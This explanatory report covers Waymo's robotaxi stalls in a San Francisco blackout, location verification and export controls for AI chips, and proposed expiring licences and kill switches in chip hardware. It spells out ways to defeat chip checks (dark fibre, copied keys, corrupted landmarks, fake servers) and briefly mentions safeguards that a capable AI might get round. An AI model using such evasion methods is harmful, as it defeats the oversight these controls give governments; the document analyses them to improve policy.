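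The city identified 42 incidents involving driverless cars between 2 p.m. and midnight, compared with six on the previous Saturday. It considers this an undercount, because its staff were busy with the emergency. A stalled Waymo delayed an ambulance by 40 minutes. Others blocked public transport vehicles, delaying one by 41 minutes.

The city could not easily get the cars moved either. Emergency dispatchers called Waymo's hotline for first responders 31 times, and one call lasted 53 minutes, most of it on hold. Passengers also had trouble getting through to Waymo. Fortune (2025) describes one who gave up on customer support after about three minutes, got out and walked.

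### What Waymo confirmed and what others inferred

Three days after the blackout, Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* confirmed that a surge in requests had created a backlog. Waymo repeated this explanation to the commission in January. The company had introduced the confirmation check early in its deployment, when it had fewer cars. At a city hearing in March 2026, its product director Chinmay Jain also named the system's "cautious approach" to dark signals as part of the problem, according to The Voice of San Francisco.

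Waymo has been less consistent about mobile service. Two days after the blackout, a spokesperson said that the outage's effect on "local connectivity" had delayed some confirmations, according to *WTF happened to Waymo during the blackout?* (Mondros and Harrison-Caldwell, 2025). Waymo did not mention this in its statement the next day or in its January filing. Experts interviewed for Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* suspected that lost mobile service had cut the cars off from the remote staff. A complete loss would not fit Waymo's account, since the requests had to reach the staff to form a backlog. Weak service may still have made the delays worse, but nobody has published figures showing by how much.

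The claim that Waymo employed too few assistants is an inference. The backlog shows there were too few for the demand that evening, but Waymo has not said how many were on duty or how large a surge it had planned for. At the hearing, Waymo declined to give the ratio of remote staff to cars, according to SFCTA, the county's transport authority.

In *On Waymo's Traffic Jams*, written for Stanford's Center for Internet and Society, legal scholar Bryant Walker Smith offered two more explanations and labelled both speculation. He suggested that the cars might have rejected the advice they received, or that Waymo might have had a poor system for sorting and assigning requests. No evidence has emerged for the first explanation. Waymo has since set up a triage system for operational problems, which makes the second more plausible without proving it.

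One supervisor at the hearing objected that some of the assistants work in the Philippines. Distance probably did not cause the stalls. The median one-way delay is 250 milliseconds from Waymo's overseas centres and 150 from its American ones, a difference too small to explain a two-minute stop.

### How the queue grows

In an example with invented numbers, ten assistants each take an average of 30 seconds per request, so together they can answer 20 a minute. On a normal day, they receive 10 a minute. If requests arrive at random and handling times vary as queueing theory usually assumes, a car waits an average of 0.2 seconds for a free assistant. At 19 requests a minute, the average wait is still only about 50 seconds.

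Above 20 requests a minute, the average wait no longer settles at any value. The number of waiting cars after t minutes is roughly

Q = (λ − μ)t

where λ is the number of requests arriving each minute and μ is the number the staff can answer. A newly arrived request then waits about Q/μ minutes. At 25 requests a minute the line grows by five cars a minute. After an hour, 300 cars are waiting and the next one to ask will wait 15 minutes, although every assistant is working at normal speed and every car is following its instructions.

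Three extra assistants at the start would have prevented this, because 13 people can answer 26 requests a minute. If the three had joined an hour later, the line would have shrunk by only one car a minute and taken five hours to clear.

A power cut can also slow the assistants' answers. Suppose poor reception delays the camera images, so that each request takes 40 seconds instead of 30 and the same ten assistants can answer only 15 a minute. After an hour, 600 cars are waiting, and the next one will wait 40 minutes. The blackout has increased the number of requests for permission and reduced the number that assistants can answer, and each effect makes the other worse.

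The formula sets no upper limit on the queue, but in a real fleet the queue stops growing once most cars are standing still, because a waiting car does not repeat its request. Before that point, stopped cars can create more work by blocking others. Smith noticed in images from the blackout that some robotaxis were blocking others. Answering requests in order of arrival would be inefficient in such a jam, because a car at the back cannot use its permission until the one at the front moves.

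### When to take the cars off the road

Philip Koopman, an emeritus professor at Carnegie Mellon University who studies the safety of self-driving cars, told Fortune that the event looked like an "operational management failure" and not a fault in the cars' software. He thought Waymo should have suspended service as soon as its cars began having trouble. At the hearing, a Waymo manager said the company waited because its protocol is to get passengers to their destinations safely.

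The city's records partly support Koopman's argument. Reports of stalled cars peaked between 6 and 8 p.m., after Waymo had suspended the service. An empty car returning to a depot still has to cross junctions where the traffic lights are out, and may need permission at each one. An operator that waits until the queue of requests is long therefore has to clear the streets while requests are already backed up. But the division between management and software is less clear than Koopman suggests, because the rule that made the cars wait for an answer was part of their design.

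Missy Cummings, a former adviser to the US road-safety regulator, said the problem was foreseeable. "This is not an edge case," Cummings told Axios, noting that California often loses power. Cummings wants federal rules for remote operations, including backup staff for a catastrophic failure. Koopman wants companies to prove that their fleets could cope with an earthquake. Both call for additional permits once a fleet grows beyond a certain size, according to Insurance Journal's *Waymo's San Francisco Outage Raises Doubts Over Robotaxi Readiness During Crises*.

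### Why a whole fleet stops together

Fleet size matters because the cars share their software and their remote staff. If each of 800 cars independently had a one-in-1,000 chance of being stuck at a given moment, the chance of ten or more being stuck at once would be less than one in 50 million. In a citywide blackout the cars are not independent, because they all face the same problem and their software responds in the same way. Waymo has four remote centres and can move work between them if one fails, but moving work does not add staff when requests surge everywhere.

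A fleet can also stop when nothing on the streets has changed. On 31 March 2026, more than a hundred robotaxis run by the Chinese company Baidu froze in Wuhan, some on elevated roads, and trapped passengers for up to two hours, according to Gioino (2026). Police began receiving reports at 8:57 p.m. and suspected a system failure, Caixin Global (2026) reports. Police found no injuries. In *Baidu robotaxi outage in Wuhan exposes system fragility at scale*, Wang mentions videos of other vehicles rear-ending stopped cars.

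### What changed in 2026

Waymo added an alert that warns its staff when requests about dark traffic signals surge. It can also now mark a region as blacked out, which gives the cars more context and reduces the number of requests. In effect, this replaces hundreds of individual permissions with one advance decision for a whole area, much as a long licence could keep an AI chip authorised through a network failure. It should work well in another blackout if the message reaches the cars before the mobile network fails. It would help less after an earthquake, when cars might send requests about rubble or damaged roads.

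Cars may meet other problems at dark junctions during a blackout. In December 2025, police directed traffic by hand at some of these junctions. According to Hogan's *Waymo Is Recalling Its Robotaxis*, Waymo recalled its robotaxis for a software update in November 2026 because they had trouble with manually controlled junctions and closed freeway lanes.

Waymo also seems to have become quicker to withdraw its cars. It had already reduced its fleet when heavy rain flooded parts of the Bay Area on 18 November 2026, and it paused the service at around 11 a.m. The Machine Record's *Waymo suspended its Bay Area robotaxi service on Nov. 18, 2026* lists two cars that stalled anyway, one of which blocked a flooded junction.

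California's Department of Motor Vehicles, the other state regulator, adopted new rules on 28 April 2026. California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026) states that companies must answer calls from first responders within 30 seconds. Emergency officials can draw a temporary geofence around an incident, and the company must direct its cars to leave within two minutes. The department can limit a company's fleet size when public safety requires it. The emergency provisions took effect on 1 July, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Autonomous vehicle regulations establishing oversight and enforcement requirements*. California DMV's *Final Statement of Reasons* shows that the department published a draft in April 2025, before the blackout, so the blackout did not prompt these rules.

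The 30-second rule addresses the hours that dispatchers spent on hold, but a quick answer does not guarantee that the car will move. Nor does a geofence guarantee that cars will stay out of the way. During a fire in Chinatown on the night of the blackout, the city sent messages at 5:32 and 5:37 p.m. telling companies to avoid the area. A Waymo still blocked a street that a fire crew needed, and at 5:53 a dispatcher was on hold trying to get it removed. If a car cannot proceed until overloaded staff respond, it may be unable to leave when ordered to.

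### The danger of waiting in the road

Stopping at once makes sense for an empty car in a car park when its owner releases a button on a phone, but on a city street a stopped car can hold up an ambulance or be hit from behind. Smith has long argued that the definition of a minimal risk condition should include a minimum standard of safety. If a car pauses in a live traffic lane where a human driver would not, it arguably does not qualify as Level 4, the SAE category for systems that can reach a safe stop without human help.

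Other defaults are possible. *Aurora Responses to Request for Information* (Interiano, 2026) describes driverless lorries that carry out a safe manoeuvre, such as leaving the freeway, if a remote assistant does not respond for any reason. According to McNamara's letter, Waymo's cars can similarly drive on and find a place to pull over if they lose communication with remote staff. But a car in a long queue for remote assistance may still have a working connection, so a rule triggered by a lost connection would not help it. Waymo has not said whether its cars have a time limit for waiting at a junction.

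Limiting how long each car waits for an answer would keep the queue short. Suppose each car in the earlier example waited at most one minute and then crossed as it would at any four-way stop. With 25 requests a minute and staff who can answer 20, no more than about 25 cars would be waiting at once, compared with 300 after an hour without the limit. But the gate would fail open after a minute, and one car in five would cross without an answer. The risk of allowing this depends on how often an assistant's answer changes what the car does. Senator Markey asked Waymo and six other companies for that figure, and none provided it.

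## Checking the location of AI chips

The United States has restricted exports of the most powerful AI chips to China since 2022, but it has no routine way to check where a chip goes after a buyer in another country receives it, and smugglers take advantage of this. In Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground*, Erich Grunewald of the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), a think tank, describes the usual method. A shell company or distributor imports the chips legally into a third country such as Malaysia, relabels them, ships them to China and disappears. Shipments range from a handful of chips to 10,000. Atlantic Council's *How the Chip Security Act could usher in an era* gives an estimate of 140,000 advanced chips smuggled into China in 2024.

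American lawmakers worry mainly about military use. Brian Mast, who chairs the House Foreign Affairs Committee, wants assurance that exported chips "don't end up in the hands of the Chinese military", according to the committee's *Chairman Mast, HFAC, Advances Chip Security Act* (2026). The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the part of the US Commerce Department that enforces export controls, has few people to provide that assurance. The Atlantic Council reports that BIS had one export-control officer for all of Southeast Asia in 2025.

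Physical inspections do not always detect diverted chips. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (Avellar and Grunewald, 2026) describes the indictment of three men affiliated with the server maker Super Micro. Prosecutors allege that after the real servers had gone to China, inspectors were shown non-working replicas with manufacturer labels and serial-number stickers. One of the men allegedly posed as an assistant from a local law firm during the inspection. One reason to use cryptographic checks is that a non-working replica cannot respond to them, even if its labels look correct.

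### Timing a chip's answer

A satellite receiver, like the one in a DJI drone, would be a poor way to locate an AI chip, because data centres often block satellite signals and smugglers have a strong motive to spoof them. IAPS's *Location Verification for AI Chips* puts the cost of spoofing GPS at as little as $200 and favours *delay-based verification*, which applies distance bounding on the scale of countries.

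The method needs *landmark servers*, trusted computers at known locations. A landmark sends the chip a challenge over the internet, and the chip signs it with a secret key that its maker built in for attestation. The signature shows which chip answered, and the landmark times the reply.

Light travels through optical fibre at about 200,000 kilometres per second, or 200 kilometres per millisecond. If the answer arrives 1 millisecond after the challenge left, the signal cannot have travelled more than 200 kilometres there and back, so the chip is at most 100 kilometres away:

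d ≤ v × t_round/2 = 200 × 1/2 = 100 km

This calculation assumes that the chip computes its signature instantly. If signing takes 2 milliseconds, the measurement can only show that a chip in the same building as the landmark is within 200 kilometres. The landmark can subtract the signing time, as a car does with its key, but each millisecond it subtracts in error reduces the calculated distance by 100 kilometres.

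A cautious verifier would use the speed of radio in air instead, because someone with a chain of microwave towers could send a signal up to 150 kilometres and back in 1 millisecond. The examples below assume ordinary fibre.

IAPS puts the precision of delay-based methods at roughly 10 to 1,000 kilometres. That is much worse than GPS and too coarse to identify a particular building, but it can be enough to show that a chip is not in China. IAPS treats this as a separate problem, easier than locating a chip anywhere in the world, and recommends that chipmakers start with it.

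### Two landmarks and a border

Suppose a country's eastern border runs straight from north to south. Landmarks A and B are inside the country, each 400 kilometres west of the border, and B is 600 kilometres north of A. A chip somewhere in the region answers both landmarks equally quickly.

| Round trip to each landmark | Distance limit | Using one landmark | Using both |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3.6 ms | 360 km | Confirmed, 40 km inside the border | Confirmed, about 200 km inside |
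| 4.8 ms | 480 km | In doubt, up to 80 km beyond the border | Confirmed, about 25 km inside |
| 5.2 ms | 520 km | In doubt, up to 120 km beyond the border | In doubt, up to about 25 km beyond |

The last two columns give the easternmost point where the chip could be. In the middle row, a circle with a radius of 480 kilometres around either landmark crosses the border, so neither landmark alone can confirm the country. But the chip must be inside both circles, and they overlap only within the country. With another 0.4 milliseconds of delay, the overlap also crosses the border and the check is inconclusive.

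An honest owner could easily end up in the bottom row. A chip halfway between the landmarks is 300 kilometres from each and could answer in 3 milliseconds over a straight cable, but real cables follow roads and coastlines. If the route is 50% longer and network equipment adds 0.7 milliseconds, the answer takes 5.2 milliseconds, even though the chip is 400 kilometres inside the border.

The best remedy is to put landmarks closer to the chips. Avellar and Grunewald suggest placing them in or near the main data-centre hubs and building denser networks around countries where smuggling is likely. A landmark in the same city as the chip would leave a margin of hundreds of kilometres.

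A slow answer never proves that a chip is in China, because any chip can answer slowly. A fast answer to a landmark near the Chinese border would be much stronger evidence, but a smuggler can avoid giving one.

### Looking closer than you are

An owner can always add delay, for example by rerouting the chip's traffic, but this makes the chip look farther away, so it fails the check. Avellar and Grunewald list added delay as a way to evade the method because it can obscure where a chip is. Added delay matters if the verifier uses delays to estimate a position, since slowing the answers to one landmark pushes the estimate away from it. If the verifier uses each delay only as an upper limit on distance, extra delay cannot turn a failure into a pass.

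To make a smuggled chip look near, an attacker has to exploit a loose time limit, copy the chip's key or corrupt a landmark.

A time limit loose enough to allow for erratic internet traffic can also let distant chips pass. Suppose compliant chips 300 kilometres from a landmark sometimes take 12 milliseconds to answer over a busy network, and the regulator accepts anything under 15 to avoid false alarms. Light in fibre can travel 1,500 kilometres and back in that time. A smuggler 1,000 kilometres away could lease *dark fibre*, a private cable with no other traffic and few stops, and answer in a little over 10 milliseconds. IAPS identifies dark fibre as a way to beat the expected delay. Carmakers made the same mistake when they set limits too loose to detect the delay added by a relay.

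Copying the key avoids the timing problem. The owner extracts the secret key from the chip, loads it into a cheap computer at the approved site, and sends the chip to China. The computer then keeps giving quick, correctly signed answers. Extraction may be difficult, but the owner has physical access to the chip and plenty of time.

An attacker who controls a landmark can falsely report a short delay. Using several landmarks under separate control would make this harder, since the attacker would have to corrupt every landmark whose report affected the result. IAPS also recommends a central registry of each chip's owner and location. A registry could expose crude copying of a chip's key, such as the same key being used in two cities on the same day.

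### Fingerprints instead of keys

*GPU Fingerprinting for Location Verification* (Tee and Happel, 2026) addresses the copied-key problem by identifying a chip from its physical behaviour, which a computer with only a copied key would not reproduce.

The researchers tested the idea on 24 Nvidia H200 chips rented through the cloud service Vast.ai. Each chip ran the program ten times from each of two starting values, for a total of 480 runs of about 2.9 seconds each. Every run produced a list of numbers, and they compared two lists by adding up the differences between matching entries. Lists from the same chip were generally much more alike than lists from different chips. The method re-identified chips with up to 100% accuracy, though the same chip occasionally gave quite different results between runs.

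The sample of 24 chips is too small to show how often two chips in a large fleet would be confused, because it contains only 276 possible pairs, while a fleet of 100,000 contains about five billion. A fingerprint also has to be hard to imitate, because an owner can run the real chip as often as they like before smuggling it and may be able to train a program to predict its responses.

The fingerprint is also hard to time. In 2.9 seconds, a signal in fibre could travel 290,000 kilometres and back. To limit the distance usefully, the landmark would need the program's running time to within about a millisecond, or would have to run a separate quick exchange and somehow tie it to the fingerprint.

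*Unprivileged Topology Certificates for Cloud GPU Attestation* (2026) reports a different fingerprint that hardly changed under heavy load. The experiment used only two cards, an RTX 5090 and an RTX PRO 6000. Because these are different products, the paper acknowledges that the result does not show the method can distinguish two chips of the same model.

### Costs and the H100 prototype

Avellar and Grunewald report that someone has built a working prototype for Nvidia's H100, but they call it rudimentary and give no error rates. The Heritage Foundation's *The AI Arms Race Has a Tracking Problem*, which supports location checks, also mentions an H100 demonstration and argues that the method can achieve country-level precision without new hardware. A demonstration on cooperative machines is good evidence that the chips can sign and return challenges, but weaker evidence that the method works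 when an owner is trying to cheat.

Avellar and Grunewald estimate that developing the chip software would cost under $1 million, and that a landmark network would cost between $2.5 million and $12.5 million a year. Spread over 100,000 chips, the network would cost $25 to $125 per chip each year, which is small compared with the price of an advanced AI chip. IAPS has a lower estimate for a software-only system, under $1 million to set up and maintain for several years. The difference probably depends on how many landmarks the system needs, and the two-landmark example suggests that a sparse network would be unable to confirm the location of many chips whose owners report it truthfully.

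These figures leave out the cost of investigating failures. If 100,000 chips were each checked once a day and one check in 1,000 wrongly failed, there would be 100 false alarms every day. An automatic retry would clear many of them, but a damaged cable could make all the chips in a data centre fail the check repeatedly.

### Chips that cannot answer

A chip in a crate has no power or network connection, so it cannot respond to a landmark. Avellar and Grunewald identify this as a blind spot between export and installation, which is when the shell companies Grunewald describes do their relabelling. A registry could help by recording the date by which each chip should first report from its approved site. If a chip missed that date, BIS would learn that something was wrong, but perhaps months after the chip had reached China.

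Some legitimate data centres also keep their machines off the internet for security. These machines can't reply to the landmarks, so the regulator can't tell them apart from smuggled chips whose new owners have blocked the landmarks, and it needs another way to check these data centres.

Officials could check a chip's location without a network connection by having its owner send it in for inspection. Under a scheme that Avellar and Grunewald describe, BIS would pick chips at random by serial number and give their owners 24 to 48 hours to send them to a nearby American embassy, consulate or commercial office. Staff would check each chip and return it. The burden on data centres should be modest, since they already remove faulty chips. In a fleet of 1,056 Nvidia chips at an American supercomputing centre, technicians replaced about 0.45% a year.

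The short deadline makes it hard to bring a chip back from abroad in time. A smuggler might manage it once by flying a chip from Shenzhen to Kuala Lumpur, but would struggle to do so repeatedly without disrupting the data centre in China. Embassy staff would also have to recognise fakes, including a different chip with the right serial number on it.

### The Chip Security Act

In May 2025, members of both parties introduced the Chip Security Act in Congress. The original House bill (Office of Representative Bill Huizenga, *Chip Security Act*, 2025) would have required location verification for exported AI chips within 180 days of becoming law. Later versions gave the government more time and more choice of method.

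The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved a revised bill by 42 votes to 0 on 26 March 2026, according to FastDemocracy's *Chip Security Act*. The Congressional Budget Office's *H.R. 3447, Chip Security Act* (2026) estimated that BIS would need the equivalent of ten more full-time staff, at a cost of $12 million from 2026 to 2031.

*Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33* (Huizenga, 2026), proposed in June, would add a further version to the annual defence bill. Within a year of enactment, the Commerce Department would have to require a "chip security mechanism" for advanced data-centre chips sent abroad. The mechanism would have to allow reliable checks on whether anyone has illegally diverted a chip to a country under an American arms embargo, such as China. Permitted methods include landmark servers, regular on-site audits and, for chips under the continuous control of an American company,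 periodic declarations that all of them are accounted for.

Under this text, the department could not use the Act to demand physical changes to the chips or to regulate chips inside the United States. It could require companies to tell BIS, after a reasonable time for repairs, when a mechanism fails to confirm that a chip is still in a permitted place. If a network cable broke, the company would therefore face questions before any accusation, and the chip would keep working in the meantime.

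The amendment states that nothing in it directs the department to require mechanisms that hinder a chip's function, "such as a kill switch or geofencing mechanism". A *kill switch* would let someone disable the chip remotely. Geofencing here means that the chip would stop or slow down outside its permitted area. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund's *The Chip Security Act*, which argues for the bill, claims that it "explicitly forbids" these mechanisms, but the June wording does not ban chipmakers from adding them and leaves the department's powers under other laws intact.

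By November 2026 the Senate's version of the defence bill included the Act, although the Trump administration had not endorsed it, according to The Korea Times' *US lawmakers push for tougher China export controls in defense bill* (2026). On 4 December, Eastland reported in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales* that leaders of both chambers had agreed to put the Act in the final defence bill with minimal changes. Congress had not yet released the final text. The Act becomes law only if both chambers pass the bill and the president signs it, but Congress has passed a defence bill every year for half a century.

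### A location check and an off switch

Delay-based verification is only part of a gate, because a chip that fails the check can keep operating. Officials can then ask for an explanation, send inspectors, prosecute or refuse the owner further exports. Avellar and Grunewald recommend starting with the timing check, then inspecting in person or by video if something looks wrong.

A chip that fails the location check keeps working, so a false alarm does less harm than it would in a system that shuts the machine down. A hospital renting a chip would notice nothing if a landmark went offline for a day, so regulators can set a fairly strict time limit. But a chip already in China also keeps working after failing the check, and American inspectors cannot easily go there to retrieve it.

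IAPS discusses a further step called "region locking", which would disable or slow a chip whose location nobody could verify. That would require an enforcement mechanism inside the chip, and the regulator would have to decide how long a chip could run normally without a successful check.

Such proposals help explain why buyers suspect that a location check could become a *back door*, a hidden way around a device's security. In July 2025, China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia to explain alleged back-door risks in the H20, a less powerful chip made for the Chinese market. The regulator pointed to calls by American lawmakers for tracking features in exported chips. Nvidia denied that its chips had back doors and argued publicly against kill switches.

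Signing a random number does not give the landmark control of the chip or access to the customer's data. But a Chinese buyer cannot easily tell whether the same software also accepts other commands, or whether a later update will add some. Even a location check that does nothing else could reveal the site of a data centre that its owner wants to keep secret. China therefore has reason to object whether or not a back door exists.

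American security specialists have also objected. The Center for Cybersecurity Policy & Law's *Congress Proposed Chip Security Act Threatens to Create New Cyber Vulnerabilities* compares the Act with the Clipper chip, a 1990s American encryption device with built-in government access, which only one commercial phone ever used. The comparison is loose, because Clipper let officials decrypt conversations and a location check does not. The centre's warning about new vulnerabilities is stronger, since any software that communicates with outside servers gives hackers something else to attack. Letting the owner start each check, as Avellar and Grunewald propose, would reduce this risk because the chip would not have to accept unexpected requests.

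### Would foreign customers leave?

The Semiconductor Industry Association called the proposed mechanisms "new, untested, and potentially infeasible", according to Townhall's *Congress Should Pass a Clean NDAA* (2026). In that article, a former congressman argues that the Act and two other chip bills would drive customers to foreign suppliers. In 1998 Congress put commercial satellites under the same export rules as missiles, and foreign manufacturers responded by advertising satellites with no American parts. Huawei shipped 572,000 AI chips in China in the first half of 2026, up from just over 300,000 a year earlier, according to the article.

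Huawei's growth shows that Chinese buyers have an alternative to American chips, but it came before any American law required location checks, so it cannot show how such checks would affect sales. A buyer in Malaysia might accept a location check if the only other option were no American chips, but might prefer a Chinese chip if it were good enough.

Supporters answer that better verification could make exports easier. The Atlantic Council wants a "trusted trade" programme for partner countries, and Huizenga's amendment would direct the Commerce Department to recommend where export rules could be more flexible for chips with security mechanisms. The amendment would also let the department waive the requirements if they unduly burdened American competitiveness and certain other conditions held. On feasibility, the Center for AI Safety Action Fund points out that the Act does not mandate one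 technology and allows audits for offline data centres. It adds that companies, not the government, would have to show where the chips are.

### Nvidia's Fleet Intelligence

Nvidia was building software that could check the location of chips while the industry was calling such checks untested. It announced the software in December 2025 as an optional tool for data-centre operators, and later named it *Fleet Intelligence*. *Nvidia's new monitoring software shows where AI GPUs are running worldwide* (Jacobs) describes it as an open-source program that the customer installs. The program collects data on each chip's location, temperature, power use and performance, and sends them to a dashboard in Nvidia's cloud. It cannot disable chips or change how they run.

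Jacobs doubted that an optional tool would do much against smuggling, because a smuggler could decline to install it. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia tightens tracking of AI GPUs in Southeast Asia* reported in November 2026 that Nvidia had since begun requiring computing providers in the region to enrol if they wanted to become official partners, a status that brings preferred access to its chips. The software remained voluntary elsewhere.

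On 30 November, Nvidia announced that it would require Fleet Intelligence at all neoclouds (companies that specialise in renting out AI computing power) outside the United States. During an audit, a provider can use the software to show BIS which chips it has and where they are. Nvidia will also inspect some customers' sites after delivery. TechRadar's *Buying Nvidia GPUs overseas now comes with new strict guidelines attached* notes that Nvidia has not disclosed any penalties for providers that refuse. Nvidia has not given a start date either, according to TecnoAndroid's *Nvidia Fleet Intelligence obbligatorio per i neocloud esteri* (2026).

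Nvidia says the software already covers more than 100,000 chips, so location reporting in general is no longer untested. But that total is smaller than the estimated number of chips smuggled into China in 2024 alone. The new requirement also applies to neoclouds, so it would not cover a shell company that presents itself as a manufacturer or a university supplier.

It is also unclear how reliable the location data would be if the operator were dishonest, since the program runs on the operator's own servers. On Blackwell and Vera Rubin chips, the two newest generations, attestation can show that a chip is genuine but cannot by itself show where it is. Avellar and Grunewald report that Nvidia is developing a location check based on communication delays between the chip and Nvidia's servers. According to TecnoAndroid, Nvidia has not explained how it will verify locations during audits. Outsiders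 therefore cannot tell whether it will treat each delay as a strict limit on distance or as one piece of evidence among several.

### Who is using the chip

A chip can pass every location check and still serve a company in a restricted country. Suppose a data centre in Malaysia rents 5,000 chips to a Chinese AI developer. The developer's engineers in Beijing send their data and programs over the internet and download the trained model. The chips pass the landmark checks because they are in Malaysia.

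The US government addressed this with a rule that took effect on 19 November 2026. It requires exporters to get a licence before sending advanced chips to a data centre anywhere in the world if they know the data centre will give certain foreign companies access to more than a set amount of computing power. The limit is 12 million units of "total processing performance", equal to about 750 Nvidia H100s, according to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026). The foreign companies are those that are headquartered, or whose ultimate parent is headquartered, in Macau or in a group of countries that includes China, Russia, Iran and North Korea.

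The test is therefore who owns the customer, not where the user is. An engineer in Singapore who works for a Chinese company's subsidiary counts towards the limit. Neither timing the user's connection nor geofencing the data centre would reveal that relationship. The rule instead requires exporters to keep records of how the data centre checks its customers, including who directly or indirectly owns them. If the data centre cannot or will not supply enough information, the exporter has to resolve the problem before going ahead.

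National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) explains that a foreign data centre may need American permission if it starts using chips it has already installed to serve a restricted company above the limit. The Vanguard USA reports that operators already doing so have 90 days after the rule takes effect to get a licence, and that the rule exempts commercial recommendation systems, such as those used by online shops.

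The rule separately requires licences for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, with an exception for some American companies. Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) also lists the United Arab Emirates, with a different exception. These requirements concern where the chips go, so a location check would help enforce them, but it would do little to enforce the limit on remote access.

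That limit applies to a single data centre or to linked ones that share computing resources or work. A Chinese company could therefore rent 700 H100s from each of three unconnected data centres, 2,100 in total, and stay below the limit at each. BIS can still require a licence by notifying the companies involved that it sees an unacceptable risk, but it must first find out that the three customers are the same company.

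## Expiring licences and off-switches in AI chips

A chip that fails a location check keeps running, so a government would need a control inside the chip to stop it remotely. Most proposals rely on a licence that expires, after which a smuggled chip would stop working.

Expiring licences and off-switches in AI chips are still proposals. *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?* (2026) states that such licensing does not exist on current hardware. Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, classes built-in off-switches as technically plausible but without a working prototype. The closest commercial product that Ansari mentions is Intel On Demand, which uses licences to switch on extra processor features. According to Forecasting AI Futures' *Can Hardware Save Us from Software?*, developers demonstrated an early prototype of one design, FlexHEG, in November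 2024, but it was not ready for deployment. The article found no active FlexHEG projects.

### A licence checked by firmware

*Offline licensing* lets a chip check its own permission without contacting anyone. *Near-Term Enforcement of AI Chip Export Controls Using a Firmware-Based Design* (Petrie, 2024) describes a minimal version that a chipmaker could deliver by updating the chip's *firmware*, the low-level software that starts the chip and controls its basic functions.

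The licence is a small file signed by a regulator. It identifies one chip, carries a serial number and grants a set number of clock cycles, the ticks that time the chip's operations. Petrie's example grants 10¹⁵ cycles, which would last just under seven days on a chip running at 1.7 billion cycles per second.

When the chip starts, the firmware looks for an unused licence in the chip's memory. It checks that the licence names this chip, has a higher serial number than any already used, grants a reasonable number of cycles and has a valid signature from the regulator. It then records the serial number and adds the cycles to a meter, which counts down as the chip works. When the meter reaches zero, the chip halts and the firmware looks for another licence. If it finds none, the chip reports an error and stays halted.

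An owner could cheat by restoring an old copy of the memory, so that a used licence looked new. Petrie suggests recording each licence in *eFuses*, tiny links that a chip can burn but not repair. A chip may have only tens or hundreds of these available. If it had 100 and burned one per licence, each licence would need to cover at least 18 days for the chip to last five years. Switching the chip off wastes the rest of the current licence, so frequent restarts would use up the fuses sooner.

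Owners could also stockpile licences in case the regulator later stopped issuing them. Petrie proposes requiring attestation that the chip has used its earlier licences before the regulator grants more.

In 2024 Petrie estimated that a proof of concept would take about three months and a sturdier version would take six. Public documents suggested that Nvidia's H100 already had the necessary features, including a start-up check that accepts only firmware signed by the manufacturer and a block on returning to older firmware. It was unclear how much secure memory the H100 had left for recording licences.

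An update cannot add licensing to chips that lack the right firmware features, and a smuggler who already has unlicensed chips has no reason to install one. Petrie proposes making the update a condition of the warranty or of future purchases, which would influence a cloud company more than a shell company that plans to disappear. The update also has to be free of serious bugs, because if the manufacturer signs a flawed version, an owner can keep using it on any chip that has not yet received the correction.

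### Thousands of locks on one chip

A single firmware check gives an attacker a single target. Petrie (2025), in *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute*, proposes spreading thousands of small circuits, called security blocks, across each new chip. Every block independently requires permission, using the challenge and response method:

1. When the chip powers on, the block sets its allowance to zero and generates a random 128-bit number.
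2. The chip sends the number out, probably through its owner, to an authoriser such as a regulator.
3. The authoriser signs a licence that is valid only for that number and returns it.
4. The block checks the signature and, if it is valid, adds a set amount to the allowance.
5. The block subtracts one for each operation it performs. At zero it stops, until a new licence arrives.

A block needs to control something the chip cannot work without. It could, for example, contain the switch that sends data left or right depending on the first digit of an address. If the switch stops, data go to the wrong place and the chip's results are wrong. An attacker who deleted the whole block would also delete the switch, so the chip still would not work.

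Most of the block is the circuit that checks signatures. Petrie's main design uses ECDSA, a well-tested signature method, which needs about 9,000 logic gates. At four transistors per gate that is 36,000 transistors, and Petrie rounds the whole block to 40,000. For 10,000 blocks on a chip the size of an H100, which has 80 billion transistors, the share is

10,000 × 40,000 / 80,000,000,000 = 0.005, or 0.5%

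The large number of blocks is meant to make physical attacks impractical. Suppose an attacker had a 99.9% chance of disabling any one block without damaging the chip. If the attempts were independent and the chip needed all 10,000 blocks, the chance of doing this for every block would be 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰⁰, or about one in 22,000.

That calculation does not apply to a design error that all the blocks share. If one sequence of inputs wrongly increased the allowance, it would work on 10,000 identical blocks as easily as on one. Petrie therefore recommends several independently designed types of block on each chip, each simple enough for engineers to prove its logic correct. Auditors would also have to check that every useful part of the chip depends on a block to work.

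The blocks take up little space, but they complicate the chip's layout, and a faulty block could stop a customer's chip from working. Each renewal also sends data out of the data centre. Petrie estimates about 10 kilobytes per chip, although 10,000 blocks sending 128 bits each would produce 160 kilobytes. Operators who keep their machines off the internet may worry that someone could hide stolen information in this data, because it looks random.

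### Why not send a stop command?

Petrie chose expiry because nobody can reliably send an "off" signal to a chip that is in an unknown place, shielded from radio and disconnected from the internet.

*Hardware-Enforced AI Kill-Switch via Trusted Monitor* (Forzani, 2026), a Princeton undergraduate thesis, proposes a stop command for AI chips. It addresses the concern that a capable adversary could get around safeguards that run in the same software layer as the AI model. A trusted monitor outside the chip sends a 64-byte message to a small circuit inside it. The circuit checks the message using a secret key and a counter that prevents replays, then stops the chip or slows it down. The circuit also monitors data on their way to memory, at a point that neither the operating system nor the model can observe.

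Checking the message takes about 1,376 clock cycles, less than a microsecond at 1.7 billion cycles per second. An expiring licence could take days to have the same effect. Forzani wrote the design as circuit code for two GPU platforms, TinyGPU and VortexGPU, and confirmed that it accepted genuine messages and rejected replayed ones. Nobody has reported making a physical chip that uses it.

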